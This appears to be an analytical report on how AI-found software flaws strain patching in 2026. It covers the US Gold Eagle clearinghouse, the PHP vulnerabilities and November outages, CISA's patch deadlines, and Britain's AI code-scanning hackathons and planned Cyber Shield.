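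Real figures suggest that the invented ones are plausible. Between late May and early November, Anthropic's dashboard for open-source projects recorded about 150 new reports and about 23 new patches a week. Large companies have done much better with their own products. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in its October batch, after a record of nearly 1,000 in September, and credited AI for the volume, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Every organisation that runs Microsoft's software then had to test and install those fixes, and the calculation above leaves out that work. Installation can also go badly wrong, as it did with the PHP updates in November.

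Setting priorities can reduce the harm from a long queue. Microsoft's vulnerability count for 2026 had passed 4,000 by October, but only 26 Microsoft flaws had entered CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities that year. Most of the rest could safely wait if a clearinghouse could identify those 26 in advance, but nobody can do that reliably. The share of flaws that attackers use may well rise now that a model can write an exploit within minutes. Even so, there is little alternative to prioritizing when queues are this long, and CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" at the Black Hat security conference in August.

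A central ranking also can't suit every organisation. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on handling vulnerabilities, argues that at least two of the four criteria in CISA's own directive depend on the organisation applying them. In the firm's *Gold Eagle*, she concludes that no clearinghouse can produce a single order of repairs that is always right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. Fixing the image library may be urgent for a city that accepts uploads from strangers but unimportant for an office that only uses the library to display its own logo.

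### The doubts in August

A month after the launch, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive asked security experts what they expected from Gold Eagle. Alex Stamos, security chief at the company Corridor, gave the most negative answer. "There's no need for the government to step in here," he said, arguing that the private sector was already doing a great job.

Industry had moved quickly. Within about a month, the Linux Foundation had set up Akrites to coordinate disclosure, the security company Chainguard had created Athena to organise findings, and IBM and Red Hat had launched Lightwell, which sells fixes. But the three schemes overlap, which is a reason for some coordination between them. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said he and the others hoped to work with Gold Eagle, and expected "some flowchart about who you tell in what order".

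Several experts thought the promises about scanning were inflated. The clearinghouse can ask participants not to duplicate each other's searches, but outside researchers will keep running their own scans and writing directly to maintainers. Moussouris thought it more realistic for government agencies to stop duplicating one another's scans. Lorenc added that the worry about false reports was "probably a bit outdated", since organisations had become much better at sorting real flaws from nonsense. If he is right, the invented numbers in the table above overstate the third row's gain over the second. Anthropic's experience is consistent with his view, since about nine in ten of the serious candidate flaws that outside firms checked in May were real.

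Casey Ellis, who founded the bug-reporting company Bugcrowd, called Gold Eagle "currently a coordination process wearing a technical system's clothes". That description fits what the administration said in July, but it fits less well now that CISA has described the screening software, which it did in August.

The experts were more positive about sharing information on patches. Lorenc thought it was "a really important role for the government" to tell people about a vulnerability and what they could do about it. Government agencies know which industries criminals and foreign spies are targeting, and can use this knowledge to help vendors choose what to fix first. They can also suggest other protections for industrial machines that can't be patched. Some organisations write their own fixes for old software that its vendors no longer support, and the clearinghouse could tell other users about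 them. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, expected smaller operators and local governments to gain most, because they have the fewest ways to find this information themselves.

#### A store of unfixed flaws

Moussouris asked why anyone would break into more than a thousand software projects and companies if they could find the flaws "all in one place". The clearinghouse would also screen out false reports, leaving a thief with fewer to check.

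CISA's own record is a concern. Keys to its Amazon cloud accounts sat in a public code repository for six months, which Moussouris cites as a failure to pass a warning to the right people. At the launch, SC Media noted that the administration had not said how Gold Eagle would protect sensitive data. The officials' only specific answer was that they were building a distribution system designed to prevent leaks. That addresses leaks by recipients, but an intruder could also attack the stored data directly.

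The clearinghouse could limit the damage from a theft by deleting trial exploits once the software maker has them and keeping only enough detail to recognise duplicates. But this would make duplicates harder to recognise, because the best evidence that two reports describe the same flaw is often that the same exploit works for both. A firm deadline for publishing or deleting old cases would also help, with less of a drawback.

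#### Who does the volunteers' extra work?

A government clearinghouse might only be a more official source of unpaid work for the two people who maintain the image library in their evenings. They may already receive reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and independent researchers. Gold Eagle would help them if it replaced 20 overlapping reports with one that included a tested patch, but it would make things worse if it forwarded 20 confirmed flaws and asked for weekly progress updates.

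In July, officials expressed "full support" for open-source maintainers, and one told reporters that a team of engineers from industry and government was working to triage, prioritise and fix flaws. This is the best answer the administration has given, because the team would increase the capacity to fix flaws as well as the number of reports. But the administration did not say how many engineers there were, who paid them or what help maintainers could ask for.

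Moussouris suggests that governments make larger changes: fund maintainers, consider making commercial vendors liable for faulty software, and require companies that sell closed software to spend part of their profits on the open-source code inside it. Each of these would create more capacity to fix flaws. Gold Eagle is an exchange for reports, so it can add that capacity only through the engineers it brings.

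### Legal protection for companies that share

A company that finds a flaw in its own system may hesitate to tell the government. The bank in the example might worry that its regulator will ask why it ran the faulty library, or that a customer's lawyer will use the report as proof that it knew about the danger. If several banks agree on when to switch off a supplier's product, the supplier might accuse them of acting as a cartel.

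The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, confusingly also known as CISA, covers many of these worries. According to a guide for companies on Mondaq, it shields companies from liability for sharing information about threats and for sharing or using defensive measures. It also protects them under antitrust law when they cooperate on security, keeps what they share confidential, and gives some protection from enforcement by regulators. These protections concern the sharing, so a bank that reports the flaw but leaves the portal unrepaired for a year shouldn't expect the act to excuse the delay.

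Shane Barney, who used to run security at the US immigration service, told GovCIO Media & Research in *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that there was little detail about what protection companies would get for reporting to Gold Eagle. He expected companies to be most reluctant to report flaws that had no fix yet. Early coordination is most useful for those flaws, so a vague promise of protection could keep the most important reports from reaching the clearinghouse.

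The act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. At the launch in July, a senior White House official said that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged" and called on Congress to act. The Mondaq guide found widespread support for a long-term extension but advised companies to prepare for a lapse. Before relying on the act, a company should check whether Congress has extended it past September, and until when, because the protection for new sharing may differ from that for earlier sharing.

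Reporting a flaw would still be legal after a lapse. The government could still promise confidentiality in the terms for joining Gold Eagle, which the Mondaq guide suggests as a fallback. But a contract binds only the people who sign it, so the bank's customers could still sue, and the Treasury can't sign away another agency's power to enforce the antitrust laws. Large companies might accept that risk on their lawyers' advice, but a small utility with no lawyer probably wouldn't report the flaw.

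### Who is in charge, and with what staff?

Putting the Treasury in charge was one of the least popular decisions among the experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive. Moussouris said that researchers, makers and vendors had built decades of trust with the CERT Coordination Center and had working relationships with CISA, while the Treasury had neither those relationships nor the job of coordinating flaws. Stamos pointed out that Congress had given CISA the task of telling people about vulnerabilities. The administration responded that CISA was helping to run Gold Eagle and that the system would supplement existing programmes.

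The Treasury's influence over banks is an advantage. Banks have money and skilled staff and were already using the models, so the Treasury could probably recruit a first group of participants quickly. But a water utility has less reason to think of reporting a flaw in its pump controllers to the Treasury.

The detailed work falls largely to CISA and Carnegie Mellon, and both are short of people. CISA has lost more than a third of its workforce. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the administration also ended an important mechanism for working with industry and froze many of the agency's partnerships with infrastructure operators. Moussouris said Carnegie Mellon's CERT Coordination Center could not afford enough analysts for a programme of this size. Without more analysts, reports could wait weeks or months for a review.

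Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute said that AI would help to analyse and sort the reports before they reached the analysts. That may well work for duplicates and routine checks, but it will help less when a vendor denies that a flaw exists or when five vendors can't agree on a publication date, because somebody has to negotiate with them.

Stamos's advice was to "restaff" CISA and rebuild the relationships it had lost. Even with funding, rehiring will take time to show results, because a hospital's security manager may need years of dealing with the same people before she trusts them with an unpatched flaw. The move to VINCE-NT makes staffing more urgent, since CISA now handles its disclosure cases on its own platform.

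On 4 October President Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, named with his preferred term for AI. Gizmodo reported that he had chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its stated task is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found no sign of CISA in the plan.

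The Force's task overlaps with the work of CISA and Gold Eagle. An electricity company that finds a flaw could reasonably report it to the Treasury, CISA, the Force or the Department of Energy, which oversees its industry. The Force could solve part of the problem that the experts described in August if it settles disputes between these agencies and tells companies where to report, but it will create more duplicates if it starts collecting its own reports.

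On 25 November the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a "coordinated, whole-of-government effort" that includes modernising federal systems. Newer systems would be easier to patch, an improvement Gold Eagle can't achieve by sending better reports. Companies outside the government would benefit more from having one named official in charge of each report from the day it arrives, with enough analysts to answer the finder within a few days.

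### No public count

The White House said in July that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking vulnerabilities, but gave no figures. The government doesn't appear to have published any since on how many reports Gold Eagle has received, how many flaws have been confirmed, or how many patches makers have released because of it. Anthropic's dashboard has serious faults, but it lets outsiders see how slowly patches are arriving.

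The clearinghouse could publish the number of open cases each month without naming any products. Moussouris urged the government in the summer to record a baseline, including how quickly makers fixed flaws and how often the same bugs came back, because otherwise nobody would know whether the programme had helped. If nobody recorded those figures in July, it will be hard to reconstruct them now.

The total number of reports received would be the least informative measure, since it will rise as the models improve even if Gold Eagle does nothing useful. The time from a first report to a released patch would be more informative, especially for volunteer projects and when compared with the time for similar flaws that finders reported directly. To find out whether the small city's portal was any safer, someone would also have to count how many affected systems were running the fixed version a week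 after the patch's release.

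## The PHP fixes and outages of November 2026

On 21 October 2026 organisations around the world found that they all had to install patches at once to fix flaws in PHP, a free programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. Specialists had already found the flaws and written the patches. Four weeks later, one of the NSA's classified networks failed during a week of disruption at airlines, banks and Microsoft. Officials publicly attributed only the NSA's outage to patching.

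### Two old flaws and a leak

PHP answers visitors' requests with workers, which are processes that stay in memory and handle one request after another. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) describes two flaws in these workers. If a worker runs out of memory while preparing a request's data, the clean-up code may treat the half-prepared data as valid. A worker can also keep using data from an earlier request after freeing the memory that held it. An attacker could use either flaw, with carefully built requests, to run code on the server without logging in.

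Researchers had noticed possible problems in PHP in 2024, according to TechRadar's *PHP security crisis live*. In August 2026, OpenAI and the security company Calif reported the two serious flaws on the same day, without relying on each other's reports. ITPro's *‘I've not seen anything like this in a long, long time’* says Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI scheme for finding and fixing software flaws, so the two discoveries were not fully independent.

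Wiz, a security company owned by Google, later found more ways to exploit the flaws. Its researchers said that the flaws were decades old, but that proving an attack possible took a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve". Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes them as saying that frontier models had made such proofs much easier. By that account, AI helped most with validation, turning an old weakness into a working attack.

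PHP's developers kept the reports secret for about two months while they prepared the fixes. Details leaked on 20 October, before the planned release, according to Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026), and the patches came out the next day. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and eventually millions. He was counting attempts across Cloudflare's whole network, and most of them probably failed.

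The FBI, NSA and CISA told organisations to patch immediately or take vulnerable systems offline, and Britain's NCSC gave similar advice. Many governments switched off services, including the Dutch digital identity service, Japan's online tax service and dozens of British government services. Finland's state IT provider, Valtori, shut down the government's public websites and installed patches overnight. It warned that restoring everything could take days or weeks because the systems needed careful testing, as Prothom Alo's *PHP flaws prompt millions of hacking attempts amid rush to patch vulnerabilities* reports. Valtori knew of no active attacks using the flaws, so the visible harm in Finland came from the shutdown.

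### What failed in November

| Outage | Cause given on the record | Publicly tied to security patching? |
|---|---|---|
| US air traffic control, 13 November | Excess data from routers during maintenance | No |
| Microsoft services, same week | A problem in an earlier network capacity upgrade | No; Microsoft said it had nothing to do with cyber or AI |
| JPMorgan Chase, same week | A software bug in the bank's own hardware | No; the bank called it non-cyber |
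| NSA classified network, 17 November | Updates that followed the PHP flaws | Yes, by the director of national intelligence |

The air traffic failure grounded flights nationwide. Officials told Congress that one router began flooding others with data while a contractor was replacing old copper lines with fibre, according to a news digest from ASPI (2026), an Australian think tank. The router's maker denied that its device was defective. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) notes that the aviation agency had not yet announced an underlying cause.

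Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on Fox Business that the NSA outage happened because patching after the PHP discovery had "caused some of these systems to not come back up" as expected. Unnamed sources gave CBS News the same explanation. The CBS report, *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*, also quotes the NSA, which called the outage a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". Clayton placed the PHP update about ten days earlier, but the emergency patches were almost four weeks old. He may have misremembered, or the NSA may have been installing a later update.

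The claim that patching caused most of the other outages rests on unnamed sources. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) relays a Nextgov/FCW report that attributes the claim to two people. The Washington Sun cited three sources who said that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress the same thing. The Insider's *Конгресс США уведомили, что массовые сбои компьютерных систем вызваны попытками устранить уязвимости*, a Russian-language summary, adds an unnamed congressional official's explanation that organisations were installing more fixes at once than their systems could handle. JPMorgan's statement is compatible with the patching claim, since a patch can introduce a bug, but Microsoft's is much harder to reconcile with it.

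At a House hearing on 18 November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he had seen nothing to suggest the outages were related. Clayton called them separate failures "associated with maintenance and technical changes", and the FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, saw no sign of malicious activity, according to CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*. They spoke only days after the failures. Senate minority leader Chuck Schumer asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge their conclusion and report by 1 December.

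The outages could have separate causes and still be linked by how often organisations change their systems. Clayton also told the committee that organisations were patching and upgrading at an increasing rate. If each change carries a small risk of failure, more changes will produce more weeks in which several large systems happen to fail together.

### How a correct fix breaks a working system

Suppose, for example, that the small city's planning portal runs on PHP 7.4, a version that PHP's developers no longer support. The flaws were so serious that the developers published a minimal repair for it anyway, but someone has to build PHP from its source code to use the repair. Moving to a supported version may be wiser, but the portal's code and add-ons were written for the old one, so the portal may stop working even if the new PHP has no flaws.

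The city also has to restart the workers, because until then they keep running the old code from memory, even though the fixed files are on the disk. A server may also hold several copies of PHP. In *PHP2Shell*, a post for a hosting company, Dmytro warns that an administrator can easily update the copy used for typed commands while the website keeps using another.

A restart often exposes faults that have nothing to do with the patch. Someone may have changed a setting by hand months ago without saving it, or the portal may start before the database it needs. Then everybody tries to log in at once. CBS News reported, citing sources, that the NSA kept staggering its employees' arrival times after its network came back because it feared the network couldn't handle them all signing on at the same time.

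Testing would catch many of these problems, but it is the easiest step to skip in an emergency. Linuxiac's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Allow Remote Code Execution, Emergency Fixes Released* reports that AlmaLinux, a free operating system, tested its patched PHP packages before general release. A volunteer-run source of PHP packages had no fix ready on the first day, and its users were told to get PHP elsewhere. Within a month they all had to update again. Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws* counts 18 listed vulnerabilities and more than 100 other bugs fixed in the newest version, and any of these changes could affect programs that relied on the old behaviour.

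Simultaneous changes make a failure harder to diagnose. If the city's contractor updates PHP on the same night the internet provider replaces a router, and the portal is down in the morning, neither knows whose change to undo.

### The three-day rule

Under CISA's Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June, the deadline for a fix depends on four questions: whether outsiders can reach the system from a public network, whether the flaw is on CISA's list of exploited flaws, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and whether the attack gives total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations of answers. An agency has three days if at least three of the four answers are yes. If those yes answers include the listing and total control, the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in. Other flaws get 14 days, 60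 days or until the next major upgrade.

A public website running the faulty PHP would fall under the three-day deadline even before any confirmed attack, if CISA judged the attack automatable and its effect total. An internal server with the same flaw would have a 60-day deadline. If CISA then added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws, the internal server would have to be fixed and checked for a break-in within three days.

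CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) covers the systems of civilian federal agencies. It excludes national security systems and some systems run by the Department of War and the intelligence agencies, so it would not normally apply to the NSA's classified network. It doesn't bind contractors directly, but agencies must check whether their contracts need changing. An agency that has severe difficulty with a patch is supposed to contact CISA. The agency can also take the system off the internet, which may give it more time, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

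Agencies had until 7 December to adopt the full timetable, but in June CISA had already given them three days to fix a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, a network security product. Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance doesn't address flaws with no patch. The criticism of the pace is fair. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) reports that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on CISA's exploited list, and that the median time for a complete fix was 43 days. But it also cites a CISA analysis of one large agency, where only 1 percent of the vulnerabilities fell under the three-day deadline and over 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. Postponing those fixes will free staff for the urgent ones.

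Preserving evidence may take up part of the three days. Restarting a server erases its memory, including any traces of an intruder there. In its guidance, CISA therefore tells agencies to collect the evidence before patching, and to do both within a day of the flaw's listing.

### Patch at once, or test for two days?

The state team from the earlier example has a licensing website that runs PHP on ten servers. It can install the patch today or test it for two days first. Let a be the daily chance of a break-in while the site is unpatched, B the cost of a break-in, and F the cost of a faulty fix. Let u be the chance that an untested fix fails and t the chance that a tested one does. Then

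expected cost of patching at once = u × F

expected cost of testing for two days = (1 − (1 − a)²) × B + t × F

All the figures here are invented. A break-in costs $2 million and a faulty fix $300,000. An untested fix fails 10 percent of the time and a tested one 2 percent.

A third choice is staged installation. The team patches one server, watches it for two hours and then patches the other nine. If the first server reveals eight in ten faults, and a fault caught there costs only $30,000, the expected cost of a faulty fix falls from $30,000 to $8,400. However, the other nine servers stay exposed for two more hours.

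| Hypothetical situation | Daily chance of break-in | Patch at once | Test for two days | Install in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers are scanning for the flaw | 5% | $30,000 | $201,000 | $17,000 |
| The same, but a filter stops nine in ten attacks | 0.5% | $30,000 | $26,000 | $9,000 |
| The flaw is still secret | 0.2% | $30,000 | $14,000 | $9,000 |

Testing a fix for two days saves $24,000 in expected failures, so it beats patching immediately only if the daily risk of a break-in is below about 0.6 percent. After the October leak, the risk for a public website with no other protection was probably higher than that. For a system where a faulty fix would cost as much as a break-in, testing would be the better choice at a daily risk of up to about 4 percent. The risk for many internal systems is well below that because an attacker has to get into the network first, so a rushed patch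 is harder to justify there.

Temporarily blocking attacks can make it better to test a patch before installing it, even while attacks are under way. Cloudflare gave all its customers, including those on free plans, rules that block the known ways of exploiting the PHP flaws. But attackers soon changed their requests to get past such filters. In the example, testing first is better than patching immediately only if the filter stops at least about 88 percent of attacks.

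Taking the site offline for both days removes nearly all the risk of attack. If each day offline costs $20,000, the total is $46,000, including the remaining risk of a faulty fix. That is more than the cost of patching at once but far less than the cost of testing the fix while the site is exposed. Going offline may well have been the best option in the hours between the leak and the release, when most organisations had no patch to install.

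Staged installation is the cheapest option in every row, but this assumes that the first server reveals most of the faults. Two quiet hours on a Sunday night won't reveal faults that appear only when thousands of people log in on Monday. The city's portal runs on one server, so it can't use this method unless its contractor sets up a second one. The calculation also leaves out the time a website stays vulnerable while staff repair a faulty update. Including it would make every option somewhat more expensive.

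### What a coordinator could do

A central body could ask the companies that run shared services not to make their changes on the same night. A bank may depend on a cloud provider, a payment network and a telecoms company, and each can test its own update properly without noticing that the others are restarting too. Mullin proposed a mild version of this, suggesting that companies warn customers before taking systems down for large patches. He said his department was arranging a call with industry, but added, "We're not pressuring the industry to do it." Staggering updates increases the risk when attackers are active, because the systems patched last stay exposed longest. Internal systems and those behind a working filter should therefore be patched last.

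Sharing test results would probably save more work. In October many teams must have been checking whether the new PHP worked with the same popular add-ons. A coordinator could collect their results and publish which combinations worked, which failed, and which settings had to change. The coordinator could start before the public release, as the Linux distributors did when they received the patches early. But telling more testers the secret makes a leak more likely, and this secret leaked anyway.

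Organisations that can't patch need workarounds and an accurate account of which attacks each one doesn't stop. PHP's advisory did this well. It recommended switching off the feature that reports upload progress, and specified exactly which attacks this would block. It also suggested limiting requests to 32 megabytes on websites that accept files. That limit could block an architect's large drawings from the planning portal, which is a good reason for a coordinator to test workarounds on common products before recommending them.

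People also need practice. The council of federal security chiefs planned its second government-wide tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through an imaginary emergency, for early November. It was to bring together the agencies' security chiefs and the heads of their monitoring centres and focus on AI-enabled attacks, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). The NSA's outage suggests another scenario, in which officials must decide whether to put the old version back when the patch is genuine but the network won't restart and attackers are already scanning for the flaw.

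## The UK's scans of government code and its Cyber Shield

During the PHP emergency in October, the British government switched off dozens of its services because of flaws that outsiders had found. Earlier in the year it had begun using frontier models to look for flaws in its own code, and these searches have produced results. The government also wants to build Cyber Shield, a national system in which AI agents would find weaknesses and respond to attacks on government and critical infrastructure. Most of this system is still a plan.

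### A month of hackathons

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), which the NCSC runs jointly with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), held weekly hackathons for a month. Teams from nine government organisations met in person, with help from NCSC and AISI specialists. GC3 gave the teams access to models and let them make their own tools, and each week they built on whatever had worked best. The fullest account is GC3's case study from mid-June 2026, *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

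The teams searched the public repositories where departments publish their software's source code. British departments publish new code unless they have a specific reason not to. Officials had checked this code before publication, so the teams could send it to an AI company with little further review. Public code was also an urgent place to start because attackers can read it and run the same searches.

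GC3 did not list the models the teams used, but at least one team used Claude. GC3 gave the arrival of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 as a reason for the trial.

One team ran each repository through six AI agents with separate jobs, such as validating a suspected flaw, tracing it through the code and judging the result. Each agent challenged the previous agent's work. One agent lowered a flaw's rating after finding a backup mechanism. A person then reviewed every line, checked whether flaws were exposed and dealt with the false alarms.

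Another team started with conventional scanning tools, including Gitleaks, which looks for passwords and keys left in code. A model then used the results as leads and read the source code. Other agents tried to combine separate findings into a route an attacker could take, and a last stage checked the findings. A third team turned an audit of hundreds of its department's services into five sets of reusable instructions for Claude, so that different people would search every repository in the same way.

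One of the worst flaws was in the automation around an important digital service. The department kept the code on GitHub, a site where developers store code and outsiders can propose changes. GitHub normally limits what a stranger's proposal can trigger, but this project ran an automated job whenever somebody posted a comment in a particular format on a proposed change. The job copied text from the comment into its settings and executed that text, so a stranger could run commands on the project's automation machine by writing them in a comment. From there, an attacker might have been able to steal the job's access keys, approve malicious changes and take over more of the code.

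The participants made 407 findings, and GC3 paid £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 per finding. This low figure excludes staff costs. If an expert costing £50 an hour had needed two hours to check each finding (both figures are invented), the checking would have cost about £41,000, three times as much as the models. GC3 did not publish the hours worked or the number of false alarms. It said that departments already knew about some of the 407 weaknesses and had other protections in place, so fewer than 407 were new, exploitable flaws.

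GC3 concluded that which model a team chose mattered less than how the team used it. The best results came from giving models narrow tasks within a fixed process, and many models slightly behind the frontier scanned code about as well as frontier models. Poorly planned searches wasted money on unimportant code and gave overstretched security teams more to read.

If GC3 is right about the models, Britain depends less on the newest American ones than it might seem. The United States restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 days before the case study came out, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* noted that the effect on the hackathons was unclear. A government that can do this work with a slightly older model can continue despite such a restriction, but attackers can also use slightly older models to search public code.

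### 407, over 1,000 or over 1,300

The government has since given several larger totals.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the figure | Flaws | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June | GC3 | 407 findings | Nine organisations, one month |
| 12 October | Cabinet Office | Over 1,000 "potential" vulnerabilities | Two pilots |
| 3 November | NCSC | Hundreds of potential issues | Project Dromos pilot |
| 1 December | DCMS | Over 1,300 vulnerabilities | Project Dromos, 18 departments |

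Adding these figures together would probably count many flaws twice, because the 407 findings are most likely part of the later totals. GC3 had planned a second phase with more departments, more models and code that isn't public, which fits the rise from nine organisations to 18. The NCSC's lower figure, which techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* summarises, comes from a review of the year to the end of August.

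The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) links to the hackathon case study but does not describe the second pilot. It says the two pilots together found flaws and detected "potential cyber threats", so the second may have involved watching for attacks as well as, or instead of, reading code.

It is also unclear how many of the flaws departments have fixed. The Cabinet Office said the pilots had helped to "identify and fix" over a thousand potential vulnerabilities. In June, GC3 had said only that departments had fixed all the critical weaknesses and were patching critical and high-risk ones that they judged exploitable. In the December statement from DCMS, the culture and digital ministry, a spokesperson said departments had fixed all critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the flaws, according to iTnews'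 *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws*. These more detailed accounts don't show that all 1,300 flaws have been fixed. Some may not need fixing, because a potential flaw can turn out to be harmless.

The December reports highlighted a flaw that could have let an outsider run malicious code on an unnamed government service. It may well be the GitHub flaw from June, since the descriptions are very similar.

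Arab48's *بريطانيا ترصد ثغرات أمنية في 18 وزارة وهيئة حكومية* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, adds that the figures came out a day after Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke about an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He said there were signs that the attackers had used AI tools, and ordered a review of the government's cyber defences. It isn't publicly known whether that department was among the 18, or whether searching its code would have revealed the weakness the attackers used.

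### The fall from 50 days to eight

In a speech about AI on 12 October, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said a central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as saying he wanted to build on this with frontier models. The figures date from 26 February, before the hackathons and before Anthropic had announced Mythos, so neither can explain the improvement, though a listener could easily have credited AI.

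The vulnerability monitoring service continuously scans the internet-facing systems of 6,000 public bodies for around 1,000 types of weakness. It alerts the affected organisation, explains how to fix the problem and follows up until it is fixed. The UK government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession* attributes the detection to "commercial and proprietary scanning tools" and does not mention AI. Some of those tools may use machine learning, but there is no evidence that frontier models contributed to the result.

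The fall to eight days also applies only to weaknesses in the domain name system, which turns website names into the numbers that computers use to find each other. An attacker might exploit such a weakness to send visitors to a fake tax website, for example. The median time to fix these weaknesses fell by 84 percent, compared with about 40 percent for other weaknesses, from 53 days to 32. Domain weaknesses are often easier to fix because an administrator may only have to correct or delete a record, without testing new software or scheduling an outage.

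Both figures measure how long organisations took to fix a problem after receiving an alert. Better detection, with or without AI, would not shorten that time by itself. The improvement probably came from telling the right person exactly what to do and checking that they had done it, which is encouraging for governments that can't get the latest models.

The monitoring service deals with around 400 confirmed vulnerabilities a month across its 6,000 public bodies. In one month, the hackathon teams made about as many findings in just nine organisations, looking only at public code. These findings are not equivalent to confirmed vulnerabilities, and not all of them needed fixing, but a few hackathons a year could give some departments far more to fix than they are used to.

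The Government Digital Service's *Vulnerability Monitoring Service Authorisation Policy* requires central government bodies to let the monitoring service scan all their internet-facing systems, but only recommends that they name somebody to receive the findings and act on them. Making that recommendation compulsory would be an easy improvement.

#### What reaches councils and the devolved governments

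The monitoring service is the most concrete help available to a council, because any public body in the UK can use it for free. The Government Digital Service's *Vulnerability Monitoring Service and SIEM Integration* sign-up form uses a London borough as an example. A council can also have the results sent to the software it uses to watch for attacks.

According to the Government Digital Service's *Vulnerability monitoring service* page, the scans cover addresses ending in gov.uk, which most councils use, and those of the Welsh government, the police, and the health services in England, Wales and Scotland. The page does not list the Scottish Government's address, gov.scot, but public bodies can ask the service to monitor other addresses.

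These scans check systems from outside, so they may detect that a council's web server is out of date, but they can't inspect the source code of its planning portal as a hackathon team could. The published accounts don't name the organisations in the hackathons, so it is unclear whether any council or devolved government took part.

Councils need the help. An incident in late 2025 badly disrupted three London boroughs, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government to spend £210m on public sector cyber resilience* (2026). The £210 million Government Cyber Action Plan of January 2026 covers the wider public sector as well as departments. At the start of the plan, the government admits that it will miss its target of making all its organisations resilient to known vulnerabilities and attack methods by 2030, according to techUK's *Government sets out refreshed plans to strengthen public sector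 cyber security*.

### Cyber Shield

Dan Jarvis, the security minister, announced plans for a national cyber shield in April. In May, Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, said her staff had developed a blueprint for it. Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* reports that the shield would protect energy, water, healthcare, transport and financial services. The NCSC published more detail on 7 July, according to SecurityWeek (2026).

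The Record describes pairs of agents in which a "red" agent would probe systems for weaknesses and a "blue" agent would defend them in real time, under the control of the organisations that own the systems. On a council's planning portal, for example, a red agent might find that the portal still contains the faulty image library. A blue agent could then switch off image uploads, test the patch on a copy of the portal and install it. If somebody was already attacking the portal, the blue agent could cut off the attacker's connection and warn agents at other councils.

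At national level, the plan also includes automated scans that would check the internet addresses of critical British organisations for exposed flaws and combine the results to show how exposed the country is as a whole. Other systems would automatically block known malicious domains and networks.

| Part of the plan | What it is meant to do | Public status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Red agents | Find weaknesses without constant supervision | Planned; Project Dromos does related work with people checking the results |
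| Blue agents | Repair flaws and contain attackers | Planned |
| National scanning | Check critical organisations for exposed flaws | Planned; the monitoring service already scans public bodies |
| National blocking | Cut off known malicious domains and networks | Planned as an automated national system |
| Links between agents | Let agents identify each other and share warnings | Planned |
| Core platform and data | Give industry something to build defensive tools on | First phase funded in October |

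In this five-year programme with DCMS, the NCSC will provide the platform and data, and companies will build the defensive tools. In November, the trade association techUK was still asking how its members could take part. Jarvis had argued in April that neither government nor industry could do this alone, because the government has secret intelligence about attackers and industry has the engineers to build at scale.

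#### Who decides when an agent may act

An automatic defence can itself cause damage, for example if an agent mistakes a supplier's routine connection for an attack and cuts a hospital off from its test results. After the October Budget, James Mackay, chief executive of the security training company MetaCompliance, pointed out that nobody yet knew how far the tools would act without human oversight (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026).

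Under the NCSC's plan, each organisation would keep authority over its own systems. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, system owners would authorise AI agents to make significant changes in real time. The NCSC also wants the AI to be reliable and explainable enough for owners to trust it with working systems.

There is a good reason to leave the decision to owners. Suppose an agent estimates a probability p that a connection is hostile. Let D be the extra damage if it waits for a person to decide, and C the cost of wrongly cutting the connection. On average, acting at once is cheaper if

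p × D > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (C + D)

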